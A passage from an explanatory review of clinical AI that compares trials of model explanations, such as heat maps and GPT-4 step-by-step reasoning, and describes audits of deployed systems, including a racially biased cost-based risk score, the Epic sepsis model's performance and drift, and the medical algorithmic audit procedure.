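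Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's mistakes. Their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. If the reasoning exposed errors, they should have followed wrong advice less often.

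Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also led it to diagnose one more patient in 20 correctly. This could explain up to five of the 7.2 points that separated the reasoning group from the group with little or no explanation. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every one, the reasoning group no longer had a significant advantage. Its accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 95.8% for the group that got five diagnoses. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, so it may miss a real benefit.

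The high rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from the list of five is also hard to interpret. It is based on seven cases and the rate for step-by-step reasoning is based on four, and these were not all the same cases. Some wrong answers are easier to reject than others. In the paper's example, a patient had a melanoma of the eye that had spread through the body. The step-by-step answer named it correctly, but the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, which has the wrong type of cancer but is right that it had spread. A radiologist could easily accept that answer without being especially trusting.

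The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses may stop doctors from considering others because it looks complete. They had expected that differential diagnosis, the normal medical practice of weighing several possible causes, might protect against settling on an answer too early.

GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the four groups, so doctors who copied its answers would have scored higher. The same is true of Xu's experiment, where the model was right about 79% of the time. When a model is this much better than its users, the explanation that makes people agree with the model most will score best on average accuracy. Researchers have to report the cases with wrong advice separately to learn whether an explanation protects patients.

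### Why the results differ

Wrong predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points in Jabbour's trial but had almost no effect on doctors in Xu's. This may reflect differences in starting accuracy and in the questions asked, rather than primary care doctors being less easily misled than hospital clinicians. Jabbour's participants were right 73% of the time on their own, so they had much more accuracy to lose than Xu's doctors. They also judged whether each of three diseases was a cause, so changing a correct answer made it wrong. Xu's doctors chose from hundreds of possible skin diseases, where most changes of mind replace one wrong answer with another.

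The models' errors also differed. Jabbour's biased models made the same kind of mistake for a whole class of patients, and they supplied half the predictions each clinician saw. A diagnosis of pneumonia in an 80-year-old is also believable. Xu's model made occasional mistakes, which the researchers say often involved atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image. Doctors may find some of these easier to recognise. Systematic errors are probably more dangerous in ordinary use, because every doctor who relies on the model will tend to make them about the same patients.

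Heat maps seem to do little to help or harm accuracy. Among Xu's lay participants, they added about one point to the gain from the model's right answers and less than one point to the loss from its wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. This study was one of only eight that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

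Written explanations increased both the benefit and the harm for lay people, perhaps because they state why a region matters, which viewers of a heat map have to work out for themselves. The evidence for doctors is mixed, since written explanations were associated with the smallest gain in Xu's study and the largest in Spitzer's. In Xu's study, the explanations justified a diagnosis that a separate image model had already made, whereas in Spitzer's, asking GPT-4 for its reasoning could change its diagnosis.

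Because they never test wrong advice, some studies find that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations. But the study used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would also have done well.

Expertise probably offers some protection, as the comparison with medical students suggests, but radiologists with more than a decade of experience still followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses at least a quarter of the time. Jabbour's participants knew a good deal about pneumonia, but they also needed to know that a model might infer age from bones, which medical training does not usually teach. None of these trials compared clinicians who had learned about shortcut features with clinicians who had not, although such training would be cheap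 to test.

### The "false hope" argument

Two years before Jabbour's trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* against relying on explanations for decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi later worked on Xu's trial, and Oakden-Rayner is the radiologist who inspected the labels in ChestX-ray14.

They argue that a doctor has to rely on intuition to interpret a single explanation, and may feel reassured without having checked anything. Suppose a heat map marks the lower left lung and the model predicts pneumonia. If the doctor also sees something there, they will naturally assume that the model based its prediction on the same thing, but that reason comes from the doctor, not the map. If the map marks something odd, the doctor cannot tell whether the model, the map or their own reading of the X-ray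 is wrong.

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, both internal (on new patients from the same source as the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere). They warn against requiring explanations for models in clinical use, but accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* takes a similar position on regulation. Many FDA-cleared or approved devices use models that people cannot interpret directly, so a requirement to explain them would in practice produce post-hoc explanations.

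Replacing such models with readable ones might not solve the problem for clinicians either. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people who could see how a model weighed its inputs were less likely to notice its obvious errors.

The most direct reply comes from Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agree that a highlighted kidney on a scan does not show that the model recognised a kidney, but point out that this problem mostly concerns images. In a patient's record, each input has a meaning, so if an explanation lists body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons and compare them with other test results.

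The asthma rule supports this point, but a named reason can also mislead. If the explanation for one of the biased predictions in Jabbour's study had been "age over 80", many clinicians might have accepted it, because pneumonia is more common in old people. The model gave age too much weight, and a list of important features may not make that clear.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that hospitals can demand both validation and explanation, and that validation has its own weaknesses. Trials are slow and expensive, they often include unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. The pneumonia models, for example, would have passed internal validation despite the asthma pattern, and might have passed external validation at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients just as intensively.

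Critics of explanation often compare models with drugs, which doctors prescribe even when nobody knows how they work. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat all its tools this way, and that only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because users need to recognise when it fails. A model's reliability can also change when a hospital's data change, so a successful trial is less of a guarantee for a model than for a drug.

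They propose training users not to misread explanations, and compare explanations with p-values, which researchers often misuse but have not given up. This seems too optimistic to justify showing explanations to clinicians now. Jabbour's team chose heat maps that they thought nobody could misread, and clinicians still followed the biased models. Training might change this, but someone would have to show that it does.

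The trials therefore support the claim that heat maps do not reliably protect individual patients from a faulty model. They do not show that every explanation is useless. Spitzer's radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning, although they were no better at rejecting errors than colleagues who got little or no explanation. None of the trials tested Cinà's main example, an explanation in terms of named values from a patient's record.

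Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's opacity matters insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients or to help clinicians decide well with it. The trials measured only how well clinicians decided. Jabbour recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before a hospital uses a model. Her heat maps might be more useful at that stage than they were to the clinicians, who each saw only three biased predictions. An inspector could look at the maps of several hundred patients over 80 and might notice that the maps kept marking the bones.

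## Audits of systems already used on patients

Hospitals have often bought models and checked them only years later. The two best-known failures were a score that selects patients for extra care and a sepsis warning system. In both cases, researchers found the problem by comparing predictions with patients' records, without needing heat maps or other explanations of single predictions.

### A cost forecast used to measure need

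Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

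The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, a score that reflects need equally well in both groups should satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where E stands for the average. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Such counts depend on whether doctors have diagnosed the conditions, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results pointed the same way. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

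The algorithm predicted each patient's health-care costs for the following year, and as a cost forecast it passed the same test reasonably well. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 on average and care for white patients cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate cost forecast underestimates their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination reduce the care Black patients receive.

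Behavioural probing alone would have missed this. The developers had left race out of the inputs, so an auditor could not have changed a patient's race and compared the scores. A surrogate model would only have shown how the system forecast costs, which it did soundly. The auditor needed information about the patients' health that was not part of the prediction.

To test whether the label was responsible, the researchers trained three models the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

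| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

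The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence about the cause, but it does not show whether Black patients later received more care.

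Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, and they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random within each band of scores. This difference may be due to chance (reported p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. The bias was visible only in a comparison of thousands of patients, and each doctor saw patients individually.

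### Sepsis alerts that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022), Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

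An independent validation published in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021 found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) wrongly reported this to mean that the model was correct 63% of the time. Mind Matters (2021) gives the counts.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

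The model gave an alert in 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all cases, so an alert roughly doubled its probability but still left it low. Many doctors ignored the alerts and some hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from outside tests of the Epic sepsis model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters looked for the reason and found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These findings help a hospital judge its own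 risk, but they do not identify what was wrong with the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally had lower and more variable AUCs in outside tests than Epic had reported.

One suspected cause is the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's scores may partly have reflected that suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a study that raised the same possibility and concluded that the model did not seem to get more out of the data than clinicians did. A high score that arrives after the doctor has acted improves the AUC without helping the patient. To check for this, an auditor can count only the predictions made before staff ordered tests or treatment for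 sepsis.

### A rebuilt model tested over ten years

The health news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT investigated whether such models get worse over time. Their best-known result is a fall in AUC from 0.73 to 0.53 over a decade. It comes from models they built themselves from Epic's published list of inputs, using intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They did not have access to Epic's product, so the result does not measure its performance (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022, *AI Gone Astray*).

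The researchers trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on other patients from the same years and from three later periods. They then repeated the training and testing without the inputs that relied on diagnosis codes. The table gives the average AUC of three runs.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
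| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

In October 2015, the hospital switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next version of the international diagnosis codes. A model trained only on the old codes could not use the new ones. With the codes removed, the neural network's AUC fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204, so the switch probably explains most of the original drop.

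The switch does not explain the decline of the logistic regression model, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. Epic's original model was also a form of logistic regression, so this smaller decline is probably the more relevant result, though its cause is less clear.

Yang and colleagues found another change that could have contributed. Their definition of sepsis requires doctors to order antibiotics and take samples for culture around the same time. Over the years, staff took fewer samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. This changed the sepsis labels, whether or not the disease itself had changed. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital had acquired new partners, which might have changed its patients and practices.

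Mayo Clinic Platform attributes a decline in Epic's model to changes in patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, citing an earlier STAT analysis. The pandemic cannot explain the decline in Yang and colleagues' models, because their data end in 2019.

An ordinary test would have hidden the problem, because the neural network's AUC was 0.787 when the researchers mixed patients from all years in the training and test data. A hospital could limit the damage by retraining the network on recent patients, but the researchers did not test this.

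### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 emergency and hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table gives the new version's results, with the alert threshold set at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

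| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median stay in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The same score means different things at different hospitals, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss far more sepsis cases than Emory does. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged visits did not involve sepsis.

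The analysis left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the new model's scores for such patients. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60. However, an alert might have added little for them, since staff had already begun to treat them for infection.

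AUC also depends on which patients a test includes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The overall AUC was 0.89, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Most of the other patients had gone home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, which makes them easy to rank below the sick patients. This may partly explain the higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all visits lasted less than about five hours.

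The model's AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 with the definition used to train the model, 0.94 with one used for hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance.

Two studies tested whether the new version still depends on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues saw no fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but excluding those made after the first lactate test reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. In that same analysis, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. The fall in AUC may therefore partly reflect the change in patients.

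In Wong and colleagues' study, staff received the new version's alerts while the original ran in the background. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, making the prediction more likely to be counted as correct. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the effect by hiding the predictions from staff.

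Hospitals have been slow to replace the original version of Epic's model. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

These studies measure what happened with real patients, which tests with planted flaws cannot do, but they take years. The first outside validation mentioned here appeared three years after the original model's release, and the four-system test of its successor appeared more than three years after the successor's. By contrast, a query audit of a stroke model took 16 minutes. Outcome studies also require data on which patients became ill, and they rarely isolate a cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could isolate one because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and label, and Yang and colleagues could because they had built the models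 themselves.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes an audit procedure that a hospital or developer can repeat throughout a model's use. The team includes Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, who had argued against relying on explanations of a model's predictions for individual patients. Their example is a model that Oakden-Rayner audited, which detects hip fractures on X-rays.

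The auditor first defines what the model is for and what it should improve. The hip model looks for fractures near the top of the thigh bone. Patients with a positive result are admitted under an orthopaedic team and have further scans if needed, which is meant to get them to surgery sooner. The auditor also lists outcomes that must never happen.

Next, the auditor maps how errors could arise and what they would lead to. The map covers the steps before the model, such as taking and selecting the X-ray, and the steps after it, including any point where staff might notice a mistake. The auditor then scores each possible error for severity and frequency. In the hip audit, both scores ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible death or injury, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day.

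Multiplying the two scores gives 8 for a missed fracture (4 × 2) and 6 for an unnecessary scan (2 × 3). These numbers only help the auditor decide what to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety or to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. The method can also include a score for how easily staff would detect an error, but the hip audit left this out because most errors would have been hard to detect.

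The auditor then collects the model, or access to it, along with test cases, earlier evaluations and descriptions of the data. For the hip model, these materials included heat maps for the test X-rays.

Testing starts with the auditor comparing individual false alarms and missed cases with correct results to see what the errors have in common. In the hip audit, abnormal bones and joints appeared unusually often among the errors, including cases of Paget's disease, which distorts bones, and deformities of the ball of the hip joint.

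The team could not work out how often the model failed on such patients from its errors alone, so they also had to find the abnormal hips that it had read correctly. After labelling all the abnormal hips, they found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. For example, if 20 of 1,000 X-rays show abnormal bones and the model misreads 10 of these and 15 of the other 980, its overall error rate is only 2.5%, even though it misreads half of the abnormal X-rays.

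The article does not give the number of abnormal hips, so the 50% may be imprecise. A person without medical training would probably not have recognised Paget's disease as the common element. This supports using experts, but nobody tested whether other reviewers would have found the same pattern.

The auditor also tests subgroups chosen in advance, such as age groups, hospitals or patients with a chest drain. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation of a model for diabetic eye disease that correctly cleared 73.3% of healthy eyes in two Singapore studies and 92.2% at a hospital clinic. Testing many small groups will produce some differences by chance, so Liu and colleagues advise confirming any finding on a larger sample. The auditor can also alter inputs to create difficult cases, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on COVID-19 X-rays.

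The last step is to decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or restrict its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, exclude certain patients or stop using the model. It can also set a minimum performance level in advance and switch the model off if it falls below that level. For the hip model, the audit recommended further monitoring and, if the problem was confirmed, excluding patients with deformed hips. Excluding them would protect them from the model's errors but could leave them with slower care than other patients. The procedure ends with a report and a date for the next audit.

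Few people have all the skills these audits require. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share the work, and note that clinicians with the right training are rare. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) argues that many clinical systems have nobody clearly responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting them, citing the Epic model and the cost-based score as examples.

### What an outside auditor can obtain

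Developers rarely let outsiders see a model's code and weights. Liu and colleagues think an auditor can get most of the benefit of that access by submitting new cases and recording the outputs, and they want developers to make this possible. They consider access to the complete training data a low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on its training data and still fail on new patients. A datasheet may be enough to suggest which groups the data under-represent.

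Dataset audits are still useful. Reviewing errors can reveal that a model fails on abnormal hips, but finding out why may require counting such hips in the training data. The auditor also needs correct diagnoses for the test cases, which hospitals do not always record in routine use. Reports of adverse events or complaints from users can fill some of the gaps, but they do not cover errors that nobody noticed.

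*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) used the FDA's published summaries to study 104 products for interpreting medical images, cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Most offered no explanation of their output, partly because 59% were triage products, which move suspicious scans up the queue without marking a location. Those that did explain their output usually marked a location on the image. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements, and one showed similar reference cases. None used altered images like those in the melanoma audit. The study did not examine what the summaries disclose about training data.

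A hospital that buys a model can learn more about it than the public can. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's customers can read full details of how it developed the revised sepsis model. Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required makers of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive models they supply, including the inputs, how well the training data represent different groups, and the validation results. The rule does not require them to publish this information or hand over the model. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping the disclosure requirement.

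The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to document their training data and tests, and to tell users about the systems' accuracy and known risks. Regulators will be able to demand the documentation, but the Act gives independent researchers no general right to see it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.
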